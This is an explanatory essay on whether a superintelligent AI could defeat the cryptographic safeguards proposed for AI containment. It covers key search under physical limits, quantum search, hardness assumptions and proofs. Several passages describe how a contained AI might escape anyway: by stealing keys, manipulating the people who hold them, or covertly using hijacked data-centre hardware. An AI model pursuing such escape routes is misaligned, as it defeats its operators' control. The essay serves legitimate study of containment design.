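# Whether a superintelligent adversary with vast computing resources could defeat cryptographic safeguards

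## The argument and the cryptography it is about

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep information secret and to detect forgeries. Banks, messaging services and governments use it to protect data from people who can intercept it. Since at least 2010, researchers have also proposed using it for AI containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. They worry about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, acting against its operators. A cryptographic safeguard is a protection whose strength depends on a cipher, signature or similar scheme.

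Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes running the whole AI in encrypted form while its operators keep the key. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between the AI and the machines it controls, and uses cryptographic signatures to stop the AI from replacing that program or its rules. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* describes an encrypted AI whose key is split among several custodians. If the AI behaves badly, they destroy enough pieces that nobody can send it readable data or read its output.

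The standing objection to all such schemes is that a superintelligence would break the code. Written out as premises and conclusions, it runs like this:

1. A containment scheme relies on a cryptographic safeguard.
2. That safeguard is secure only against attackers with limited means.
3. A superintelligence would have far more computation than those attackers, or far better algorithms.
4. So a superintelligence could break the safeguard.
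5. So containment should not rely on it.

Premise 3 uses "or" to join a claim about how much computation an AI could command, which depends on hardware and energy, with a claim about whether better algorithms exist, which is a question of mathematics. "Far more" computation might still not be enough, since an attacker with a million times the usual amount fails if the attack needs a trillion times. The step from 4 to 5 needs a further premise about the available alternatives, because a safeguard that might fail can still be better than none.

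### Keys, ciphers, signatures and hashes

A key is a secret value that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. Caesar's cipher shifts every letter along the alphabet, and the size of the shift is the key. With a key of 3, DOG becomes GRJ. Someone who knows the method but not the key has only 25 shifts to try. Trying every possible key until one works is called exhaustive search, and modern ciphers resist it with very long keys. These ciphers have public designs and do not rely on keeping the method secret, so an AI would gain little by working out which cipher its operators had used.

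In symmetric cryptography, both parties hold the same secret key. Caesar's cipher is symmetric, and so is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's stored data and web traffic. If an operator encrypts a log file with an AES key, a colleague needs the same key to read it, so the two must first find a safe way to share the key.

Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret beforehand. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a private key that decrypts. The first practical system available to the public was RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts. In a toy version, the recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, and publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send the message 4, a stranger computes 4³ = 64,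 divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the private key, 7, to compute 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find the private key, since 7 times the published 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Factoring 33 is easy, but real RSA commonly uses numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a feasible way to factor those on an ordinary computer.

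A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a message. The signer creates it with the private key, and others check it with the public key. With the same toy numbers, the signature on the message 4 is the remainder of 4⁷, which is 16. A stranger can compute the remainder of 16³, get 4, and conclude that the holder of the private key signed the message. Real signatures add more steps because this bare version is open to some easy forgeries. In a containment scheme, a robot arm might obey only commands signed with a key the AI does not have.

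A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 gives "hello" a fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" one beginning 185f8db3. Good hash functions are one-way, meaning that they are easy to compute but it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint. It should also be infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. An operator who records a monitoring program's fingerprint can therefore recompute it later to check whether anyone has altered the program.

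Cryptographers measure strength in bits of security. A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ᵇ basic steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. Caesar's cipher has fewer than 5 bits, and AES with a 128-bit key has about 128. The figure drops when someone finds a better attack. In 2026, a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic found one against HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had got some way towards becoming a standard. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, and doubling the key size would in theory repair the damage but make the scheme less efficient. For a scheme that starts at 128 bits, halving the bits reduces the work of an attack by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

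### What a proof of security covers

It is natural to picture a cipher as a puzzle that its human designers could not solve and a cleverer mind might. Cryptographers, however, wrote their definition of security with cleverer minds in view. The usual definition for encryption takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A referee flips a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time. The scheme is secure up to a limit of t steps if, for every attacker A that uses at most t steps,

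Pr[A guesses correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is some negligibly small number.

"Every attacker" here means every procedure that fits within t steps, including those that only a superintelligence would ever find. Christiano gives the same condition in words, saying that nobody can efficiently tell the encryptions of two different messages apart without some knowledge of the secret key. If a scheme meets the definition, a superintelligence held to t steps does no better than anyone else. Wang and colleagues build on this, writing that cryptographic guarantees hold at any level of intelligence, provided that the underlying assumptions are true and the keys stay secret.

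It is hard to show that a given scheme meets the definition. For most public-key schemes, the argument is a reduction, a proof that any attack on scheme A can be turned into a method for solving problem B that doesn't take many more steps. So if no feasible method solves B, no feasible attack breaks A. The assumption that no feasible method solves B is called a hardness assumption, and nobody has proved one for any problem that public-key encryption uses. A superintelligence that found a fast method for B would break the scheme without contradicting the proof. AES has no such reduction to a simpler problem, and people trust it because they have tried to break it and failed.

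Wang and colleagues' premise does not support their conclusion that exhaustive key search is the only attack left, even to an AI of infinite intelligence. One of the hard problems they name is factoring, and the best published factoring methods already take far less computation than exhaustive search. By the usual estimate, 2,048-bit RSA has only about 112 bits of security.

Published proofs can also be mistaken. Olejnik, a security researcher, describes a construction that hides its secret behind mathematical noise. For a family of the noise distributions the construction allows, one of its encoding steps cancels the noise, and an attacker can then usually compute the private key directly from the public key. The claimed reduction to a standard hard problem did not work as stated either. People noticed the failure within a day.

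### Three routes to a break

The claim that a superintelligence would "break the encryption" may mean any of three things, and people can easily switch between them mid-argument.

**Searching faster** means running a known attack, at worst exhaustive search, on more or better hardware, with no new mathematics. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how many steps it takes and how many the attacker can perform. In terms of the definition above, this attacker exceeds the limit t.

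The attacker could **find a new algorithm** that needs far fewer steps than any known before. The hardness assumption would then have been false, or at least too optimistic, and the attacker might not need vast computing resources. The threat from quantum computers also belongs in this category, because it comes from an algorithm Peter Shor found in 1994 that factors large numbers efficiently on such a machine.

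AI Frontiers argues that AI could well take this route. Nothing fundamental rules out someone discovering an algorithm tomorrow that solves the problems on which present encryption depends. An attack is also easy to check, since it either recovers the key or does not, and developers can use that signal to train models, starting with deliberately weakened ciphers and moving on to harder ones. AI systems could also put in many more hours than human cryptographers. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a field of a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography (schemes meant to resist attackers with quantum computers). These are good reasons to expect AI to find whatever fast attacks exist, but they do not show that any exist.

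An attacker can go around the mathematics by stealing the key, exploiting a bug in the software, picking up a signal that leaks from the hardware, or persuading a person to help. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) wrote that an AI doesn't need to break OAuth tokens, the digital passes that let one program use an account on another, if it knows how to steal them. Such attacks require no unusual computing power or new mathematics, and a longer key doesn't prevent them.

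The people who hold the keys are the most discussed weak point. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for the think tank RAND, treat humans as a side channel, a way to attack a system without breaking its protocol. They expect persuasion to be uncertain and to risk exposing the AI, and they would make it harder still by requiring several people to authorise anything important. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report, counts cryptography among the safeguards that human manipulation has already defeated. This is a fair point about the people who use a cipher, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can break the cipher itself, although people often argue as if it did.

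### The argument on LessWrong

Most of the positions that people now take on this question were already there in the comments under Christiano's 2010 post. One commenter thought the likeliest outcome was that the AI would simply break the encryption. The scheme relied on "a human-created code" to hold a superintelligence, and humans themselves break codes fairly routinely. Another appealed to the whole history of ciphers: "they've been broken, or we expect them to be broken eventually." This commenter saw an arms race in which a sufficiently able AI might crack the encryption even if it could not factor large numbers. The same commenter granted that relying on cryptography was better than not doing so, but asked whether, with the AI loose in the world, it would be any consolation to learn that we had been wrong about lattices. (Lattices are regular grids of points, and the security of Christiano's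 proposed encryption rested on the difficulty of a problem about them.)

Christiano replied by listing the ways he could be wrong. His proof might contain an error, or physicists might be wrong about physics. He might have misjudged what a quantum computer can solve efficiently, or been too optimistic about exactly how much computation the best attack would take. Each would be a mistake about mathematics or physics that existed before anyone switched the AI on, so he claimed there was "no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right". Another participant described the contest as "you vs. the cryptographic design problem, not you vs. an AI".

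This differs from most other forms of containment because a correct cipher, unlike a human guard, does not have to respond to whatever the AI does next. But the reply depends heavily on the condition "if I am right". If the designer has made a mistake, the AI may be better placed than anyone to find it, and the designer may have no way of knowing that the AI has done so.

Others in the thread questioned that condition. One pointed out that most cryptography has no proof of the kind Christiano described. AES just makes "a lot of muddle that nobody yet knows how to untangle", and the common public-key schemes rest on problems that nobody has proved hard. Another observed that secure homomorphic encryption, which Christiano needed because it allows computing on data without reading it, can exist only if P ≠ NP. This is the unproven claim that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot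 be solved efficiently. Confidence in the encryption should therefore be lower than confidence in P ≠ NP. One participant estimated the chance that such encryption exists, given P ≠ NP, at about 0.75, which is far from certain for something meant to contain a superintelligence.

A sceptic also doubted that working systems are ever free of obscure flaws, even when the underlying problem is hard. The reply was that most failures in practice come from the software surrounding the cryptography, and that in this scheme the surrounding system would be extremely simple.

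*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, another LessWrong post from around the same time, discussed AI that improves itself less explosively than some people feared. It suggested that heavy investment in encryption might keep such an AI out of parts of the economy. One commenter replied, "Encryption that an AI couldn't break is the easy part." The commenter said the hard part was everything that is supposed to keep things safely behind the encryption, and compared the arrangement to a blastproof shield held on with pop rivets and duct tape.

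A second commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that an AI might find an efficient way to factor and that people had been far too optimistic about such problems before. By this commenter's figures, Rivest estimated in 1977 that breaking a 129-digit RSA number would take around 10¹⁵ years, but it took less than 20. The example is a good one, though it combines two of the routes, because computers became much faster in those years and mathematicians also found much better ways to factor.

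The first commenter never denied that an AI might learn to factor large numbers, but argued that humans are more likely to find a problem they can prove is beyond even a planet-sized computer than to keep a superintelligence out of a real system, which has millions of places for errors and depends on people. The second commenter thought the two kinds of failure were about equally likely, and both agreed that their disagreement was one of degree.

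Some later writers acknowledge the objection from the start, and others reject encrypted containment without using it. *FHE can't save us* instead objects that computing under encryption takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times the resources of ordinary computing. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* lists among its limitations that the AI might break the assumptions behind its cryptography, and that someone might steal enough pieces of the key to release it. It also lists the difficulty of knowing how intelligent an AI would have to be to break those assumptions.

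## What more computation can and cannot buy

The time an exhaustive search takes is the number of keys divided by the number the attacker can test each second. The Bitcoin network shows roughly what a very large effort can achieve today. Its miners run warehouses of special-purpose chips that only compute SHA-256 hashes, looking for rare outputs. In late November 2026 their combined rate was about 1.04×10²¹ hashes a second, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

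Mining chips can't test AES keys, but computing a hash and testing a key take broadly similar amounts of computation, so the table counts each hash as one key tested. The last column is for an attacker with a billion networks like this one.

| Key length | Time to try every key at Bitcoin's rate | With a billion times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.02 seconds | 18 trillionths of a second |
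| 80 bits | 19 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 128 bits | 10 billion years | 10 years |
| 256 bits | 3.5×10⁴⁸ years | 3.5×10³⁹ years |

The whole network would need about three quarters of the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. A billionfold increase in hardware would cut that to a decade, but would make no useful difference for a 256-bit key. On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, so the expected times are half of these.

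Wang and colleagues make a similar calculation in *Governable AI*. They give each of the world's 8 billion people a 128-core, 3 GHz processor, with each core testing one key per clock cycle, for a total of 3.1×10²¹ keys a second. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take 3.8×10⁵⁵ seconds. They give half that, 1.88×10⁵⁵ seconds or about 6×10⁴⁷ years, as the time to exhaust the key space, but it is the average time to find the key. The rest of the arithmetic is right. They call their assumption unrealistically optimistic, but the combined processors would be only about three times as fast as the Bitcoin network. This hardly affects the conclusion, since a machine a trillion times faster would still need 6×10³⁵ years.

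The defender can also lengthen the key. Schneier (2009) pointed out in *The Doghouse* that the work of encrypting grows slowly with key length, while the work of searching for the key doubles with every added bit. By his figures, AES-256 was about 40% slower than AES-128. Threefish, a cipher he helped design, ran slightly faster with a 1,024-bit key than with a 256-bit one.

### The energy floor

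Nobody knows how fast a superintelligence could make its hardware, so it helps to look for a limit that applies to any hardware. One candidate comes from thermodynamics. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to a fixed state whatever it held before, and Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 K this comes to 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times less.

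A machine that erased one bit for each key and spent no energy on anything else would only be counting through the keys, without testing them.

| Bits erased | Minimum energy at 300 K | Minimum energy at 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 9.8×10¹⁷ joules | 9.8×10¹⁵ joules |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 3.3×10⁵⁶ joules | 3.3×10⁵⁴ joules |

The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Counting to 2¹²⁸ at room temperature would take at least 270 terawatt-hours, or about three days' supply. Cooling the machine to 3 K wouldn't help on Earth, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

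Even at 3 K, counting to 2²⁵⁶ would consume the Sun's entire output, about 1.2×10³⁴ joules a year, for 2.7×10²⁰ years. That is as much energy as 27 billion stars like the Sun would give out if each shone for ten billion years.

In his 1996 textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier used thermodynamics to argue that no computer made of matter and occupying space could search through all 256-bit keys. He assumed that each bit change uses energy kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, which he set at 3.2 K. At that rate, the Sun's output for a year could run a 187-bit counter through all its values. Capturing all of the Sun's output for 32 years with a shell around it would provide enough energy for a 192-bit counter, and a typical supernova, excluding neutrinos, would provide enough for a 219-bit counter. Schneier reprinted the argument in 2009 to mock a product with a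 49,152-bit key.

Testing keys takes far more energy than counting them. *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (Karagiannis, 2026) counts 200 uses of the cipher's substitution step in one AES-128 encryption, and each use contains 32 AND gates. If every AND gate erased one bit at Landauer's minimum energy, testing 2¹²⁸ keys at room temperature would take about 58 years of the world's electricity, compared with three days for counting them. Real chips from the early 2010s used about a billion times that minimum for each operation.

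In the mailing-list post *Ultimate limits to computation*, Finney (2009) tried to design a machine that could do the 128-bit search. He started from a theoretical design by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for a processor 400 nanometres wide that performs a billion instructions a second on 60 billionths of a watt. Allowing about a thousand instructions per key and four months for the search, he would need 10²⁵ processors, which would fit inside a cube about 220 metres on a side, and four times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. The processors would therefore sit in space, scattered over a disk of solar collectors with four times the Earth's area. He thought that robots might assemble this out of asteroids within 50 years. He had rounded the work down by a factor of more than three, so the search would take about a year instead of four months, but a civilisation that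 could rebuild parts of the solar system could still search for a 128-bit key.

### Computing below the floor

Cryptographers noticed a gap in Schneier's argument long ago. Goldberg (2001) wrote in another mailing-list post, *septillion operations per second*, that the explanation wasn't correct and told readers to look up reversible computing.

Landauer's limit applies to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original values. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. A reversible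 search machine could test a key, run the test backwards to restore its memory, and step its counter to the next key, repeating this without erasing anything until it found the right one.

In practice every computer wastes some energy, if only because correcting errors means erasing them. But a reversible machine has no known minimum energy use per step, so the energy floor doesn't rule out a 256-bit search.

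A different limit applies to speed. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass were converted to usable energy, it would have 9×10¹⁶ joules and could perform at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second.

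At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would perform 2²⁵⁶ steps in 36 seconds. Testing an AES-256 key takes at least 8,832 steps, counting only the AND gates, so the full search would take nearly four days. This will surprise anyone who has read that physics rules out a 256-bit search.

The machine's builders, though, would have to turn the whole planet into energy and keep perfect control of it. Lloyd describes the memory as a plasma at about a billion kelvin and compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine could tolerate less than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, clearing the errors would take 4×10²⁶ watts for each kilogram of the planet, slightly more than the entire output of the Sun. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach these limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit for parallel work a thousand times lower,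 which would turn the 36 seconds into ten hours.

Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit. A machine of this kind with the mass of the Earth would need some 60,000 years to perform 2²⁵⁶ single operations, and around 500 million years to test every AES-256 key. But a one-kilogram machine could test every AES-128 key in under four minutes. Nobody can build either machine, though no known law of physics protects a 128-bit key from search, so its security depends on the state of engineering.

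A 512-bit key would be too long to find by exhaustive search. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites an earlier estimate by Lloyd that the universe has performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible 512-bit keys, far more than that limit, while the number of 256-bit keys, about 10⁷⁷, is well below it.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can search for a key in fewer steps than an ordinary computer. With N possible keys, an ordinary search takes N/2 tests on average, while an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 takes about (π/4)√N. Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024), of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describe Grover's algorithm in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery* as, in most cases, the best known quantum attack on ciphers such as AES.

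The algorithm works on all the candidate keys together, in a superposition. Each key has a number called its amplitude, and measuring the machine yields one key, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Suppose there are four keys. Each starts with an amplitude of ½, so a measurement would find the right one a quarter of the time. The algorithm applies the test once to the whole superposition, which flips the right key's amplitude to −½. The average of the four amplitudes is now ¼. The next operation reflects every amplitude about that average, so an amplitude a becomes 2×¼ − a. The wrong keys' amplitudes become 0 and the right key's becomes 1, so a measurement is certain to find the right key.

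The more possible keys there are, the less each round shifts the amplitudes. Finding a 128-bit key takes about 1.4×10¹⁹ rounds, which have to run one after another because each starts from the state the previous one left.

An attacker can divide the keys equally among S quantum computers. Each machine then has N/S keys to search and needs about √(N/S) rounds, so the search finishes √S times sooner than on one machine. With S ordinary computers, it would finish S times sooner. Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* proved that there is no better way to use the quantum machines, even if quantum states link them, and that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's on a single machine. Both results apply to a superintelligence that only runs the test on keys and looks at the answer. They don't cover an attacker who studies how AES works inside and finds a method faster than search.

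More recent work has tried to get around the square-root limit. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) considers the easier problem of finding only part of the answer, which a quicker algorithm can solve. Running that algorithm in parallel in a straightforward way did no better than established parallel versions of Grover's algorithm. Another group used AI-guided search to discover new parallel versions and verified them formally. Karagiannis calculated that these give an attacker no advantage against a single key, and an advantage of at most 0.57 bits when finding any one of many keys is enough.

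The rounds of a quantum search must run one after another, so counting only the total number of operations can make an attack look much easier than it is. Jaques (2024), a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, gave an example in a talk. An early estimate put an attack on AES-128 at 2,953 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and 2⁸⁶ gates, or elementary operations. The Bitcoin network computes 2⁸⁶ hashes in 36 hours, but it does so with chips that all work at once, so the comparison doesn't show that 128-bit keys are close to being broken.

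In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the security engineer Valsorda estimated the machines and time the attack would need, on assumptions that favour the attacker. He assumed a quantum computer that performs a gate every microsecond and runs for ten years without a fault. In an efficient circuit, each test of an AES-128 key takes 232 gates in a row, so one machine would need about 100 million years. To finish in ten years, the attacker would need 140 trillion machines, each with 724 error-corrected qubits. For AES-256, the number of machines is 2¹²⁸ times larger, about 5×10⁵², more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

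Speed helps this attacker much more than numbers do. Making the machines ten times faster cuts the number required by a factor of a hundred. With gates a million times faster, at a trillionth of a second each, 140 machines could find an AES-128 key in ten years. Published estimates for error-corrected gates range from one to some tens of microseconds, which is far slower. A superintelligence might be good at this kind of engineering problem, but even with the faster gates, AES-256 would require 5×10⁴⁰ machines.

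Karagiannis gave a computer-checked proof of the relationship, starting from Zalka's bound. If one machine would need L steps in a row and the attacker has time for only D, the attack takes at least (L/D)² machines. The US standards agency, NIST, considers three values of D. According to *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026), these represent roughly a year, a decade and a millennium of computing, and the larger values also assume much faster machines. The AES-128 figures below are Karagiannis's, and the AES-256 figures are the same values multiplied by 2¹²⁸ before rounding up.

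| Steps the attacker has time for | Machines for AES-128 | Machines for AES-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 3.9×10²² | 1.3×10⁶¹ |
| 2⁶⁴ | 140 million | 4.7×10⁴⁶ |
| 2⁹⁶ | 1 | 2.6×10²⁷ |

These figures are based on an older circuit than Valsorda's, and using his would cut most of them by a factor of about 4,000. They also rest on the assumption that testing an AES-256 key takes no longer than testing an AES-128 key, which makes the attack look easier than it is.

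Zalka's bound implies that Finney's disk of solar collectors would take nearly three trillion years to break a 256-bit key, even if all of it worked as one enormous quantum computer. Its 10²⁵ processors would speed up the search by a factor of only about 3×10¹². Finney had thought that such a computer might break a key of that length.

A machine close to Lloyd's limits for ordinary matter might succeed, though. Suppose every atomic nucleus in a lump of rock served as a flawless qubit and took part in 10¹⁵ gates a second. Using Valsorda's circuit, a lump of about 3×10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of a small asteroid, could search 2²⁵⁶ keys in a year. This ignores error correction and nearly every other practical difficulty, so it is no reason to distrust AES-256 today. Anyone still worried could use a cipher with a 512-bit key, which would take a machine more massive than the observable universe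 to search in the same time.

### Whose computation counts

The standing objection assumes that a superintelligence would have vast computing power. *Governable AI* doesn't clearly separate the two either. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary of "infinite intelligence", which knows every detail of the system and can compute the best possible attack. An adversary that literally fit this description could compute the key. Their estimate of 6×10⁴⁷ years makes sense only if the AI has unlimited insight but limited hardware.

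This is a reasonable way to think about a contained AI, because it has the hardware its operators give it. Suppose it secretly took over a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to test ten billion keys a second. Their combined rate would be 10¹⁵ keys a second, about a millionth of the Bitcoin network's rate. The AI would find a 64-bit key within about five hours, but it would need up to 38 years for an 80-bit key and 10¹⁶ years for a 128-bit one. During the search, the chips would not be doing the work their owners expected.

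To do better, the AI would have to gain access to computers elsewhere or persuade somebody to run the search for it. Either way, it would already be affecting the outside world through a channel its operators had not allowed, so containment would have failed whether or not it went on to break a cipher.

Some safeguards do face attackers with their own hardware. A government, a criminal group or an uncontained AI might steal an encrypted copy of an AI and use all its computing power to try to decrypt it. The operators can't limit that power, detect the search or take the copy back, so the encryption has to withstand future computers for as long as anyone might want the contents. A signing key doesn't have to stay secure for as long, because operators can replace it every year. An attacker who works out the old key after the machines have stopped accepting it can't use it to command them.

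A 256-bit key is well worth the small amount of extra computation for an encrypted copy that might leave the building, although 128 bits is already far more than enough against a key search by the AI inside.

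## How hardness assumptions are justified

A longer key stops an attacker who can only try keys, but it may do little against one who has found a shortcut. Nobody has proved that the problems behind modern ciphers have no feasible shortcuts. People believe there are none based on several kinds of evidence, some of which would count for much less against an attacker far better at mathematics than any human.

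### One-way functions

Most of cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. The formal definition is another game. A referee picks a random string x of n bits, computes f(x) and gives the attacker only the result. The attacker wins by finding any input with that output, whether or not it is x. An easily computed function f is one-way up to a limit of t steps if every attacker A that uses at most t steps satisfies

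Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The probability covers the random choice of x and any random choices A makes. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, states hardness assumptions in general with the same three numbers: the size n, the time t and the success probability ε.

Theorists often use an asymptotic version instead. It assumes that for any attacker whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the chance of success eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. This version doesn't specify how secure any particular key length is.

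An attacker's probability of success can't be zero, because a guess might be correct. If each output comes from only one input, an attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs wins about once in 280 trillion games.

How x is randomly chosen also matters. Three quarters of the products of two random whole numbers are even, so 2 is an obvious factor. RSA relies on factoring being hard, so it avoids these easy cases by multiplying two large primes.

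### What P ≠ NP would and would not settle

If P = NP, there are no one-way functions in the asymptotic sense. Suppose an attacker wants to reverse f on an output y. The attacker asks, "Is there an input that starts with 0 and gives y?" A suitable input would be easy to check, so if P = NP, some efficient procedure answers the question. The attacker then asks about the second bit, and recovers a 128-bit input after 128 questions. (The procedure might still be useless in practice, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as efficient in this theory.)

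P ≠ NP may not imply that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP means that for some problems with easily checked solutions, every efficient method fails on at least some inputs. Those inputs could be so rare, or so hard to find, that nobody could make keys from them. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described possible worlds in which P ≠ NP but one-way functions don't exist.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 encryption scheme illustrates this difference between the worst case and the average case. It was based on the subset-sum problem, which is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for all its instances would prove P = NP. But the key holder had to be able to solve the instances used in the scheme, so Merkle and Hellman started with easy ones and disguised them. In 1982, Adi Shamir found an efficient way to solve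 the disguised instances, which did not make subset sum any easier in general.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would add little support for the security of RSA. Most theorists doubt that factoring is NP-complete, so factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

### Why nobody has a proof

Proving that a function is one-way in the asymptotic sense would also prove that P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. AI has recently made progress on a related problem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded this analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

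The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of larger tables are still easy to compute, but the best known method for the permanent of an n × n table takes about 2ⁿ operations. Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must have at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates, where Ω leaves out an unknown constant factor. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

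A cryptographer would want a bound near 2¹²⁸ at a specific problem size, for a problem that encryption can be built on. These bounds don't provide that, and they cover only circuits that add and multiply, while an attacker's computer can also work on individual bits. According to 张 (2026), in the *Science and Technology Daily* (China) article *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, Oxford researcher Varun Kanade said that resolving P versus NP would still need new mathematical methods.

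In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found one reason why it is difficult to prove that a function is hard. Mathematicians usually look for a property that the function has but that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a large share of all possible functions have the property and a computer can check for it reasonably quickly, given a complete table of the function's outputs.

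A natural proof that some problem needs large circuits relies on a property that separates random truth tables from those that small circuits produce. An attacker could use that property to break codes, because cryptographers use strong one-way functions to build small circuits whose outputs are supposed to pass for random. So if strong one-way functions exist, no such proof can exist, and neither can a natural proof that those functions are secure.

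The barrier rules out only one style of proof. A superintelligence might find a proof of another kind, which would help the defenders.

*What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) suggests basing security on problems that no algorithm can solve. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. More computing power doesn't remove this contradiction. But results like this concern infinitely many inputs, while a cipher has a finite number of keys, which an attacker could in principle try one by one. Zhang acknowledges this gap, and the paper's encryption scheme, which is based on quadratic equations, relies on an ordinary hardness assumption.

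### Reductions

Much of the mathematical evidence in cryptography consists of reductions from a scheme to a better-known problem. Michael Rabin published a particularly clean one in 1979. His scheme encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. The recipient decrypts by finding square roots modulo N.

Suppose N is 33, as in the toy version of RSA, and somebody has a machine that finds these square roots. To factor 33, the person picks a random number, say 7, squares it to get 49, and gives the machine 16, the remainder when 49 is divided by 33. Four numbers below 33 have squares that leave this remainder: 4, 7, 26 and 29. The machine is given only the 16, so its answer can't depend on which of the four the person picked, and half the time it returns 4 or 29. If it returns 4, the difference 7 − 4 = 3 is a factor of 33. If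 it returns 29, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33. If it returns 7 or 26, the person tries again with another number.

Anyone who can extract square roots modulo N, the product of two large primes, can factor N with a few extra steps. With RSA, someone who factors N can decrypt messages, but nobody has shown that someone who can decrypt messages can factor N, so breaking RSA might be easier than factoring.

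The extra steps in a reduction can greatly weaken the proof's guarantee. If a reduction turns an attack of t steps into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ × t steps, and the underlying problem has 128 bits of security, the proof guarantees only 88 bits for the scheme. Cryptographers call such a reduction loose. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, points out that the theorem behind ML-KEM, the main US standard for agreeing on a shared key in a way meant to resist quantum computers, is loose and that its designers' documentation doesn't give the size of the loss. Bernstein had exploited a gap of this kind in FrodoKEM, a scheme with a reputation for caution. If people send 2⁴⁰ encrypted messages to one FrodoKEM key of the smallest size, a large attack that is feasible today can decrypt one of them. FrodoKEM's designers renamed that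 version and replaced it.

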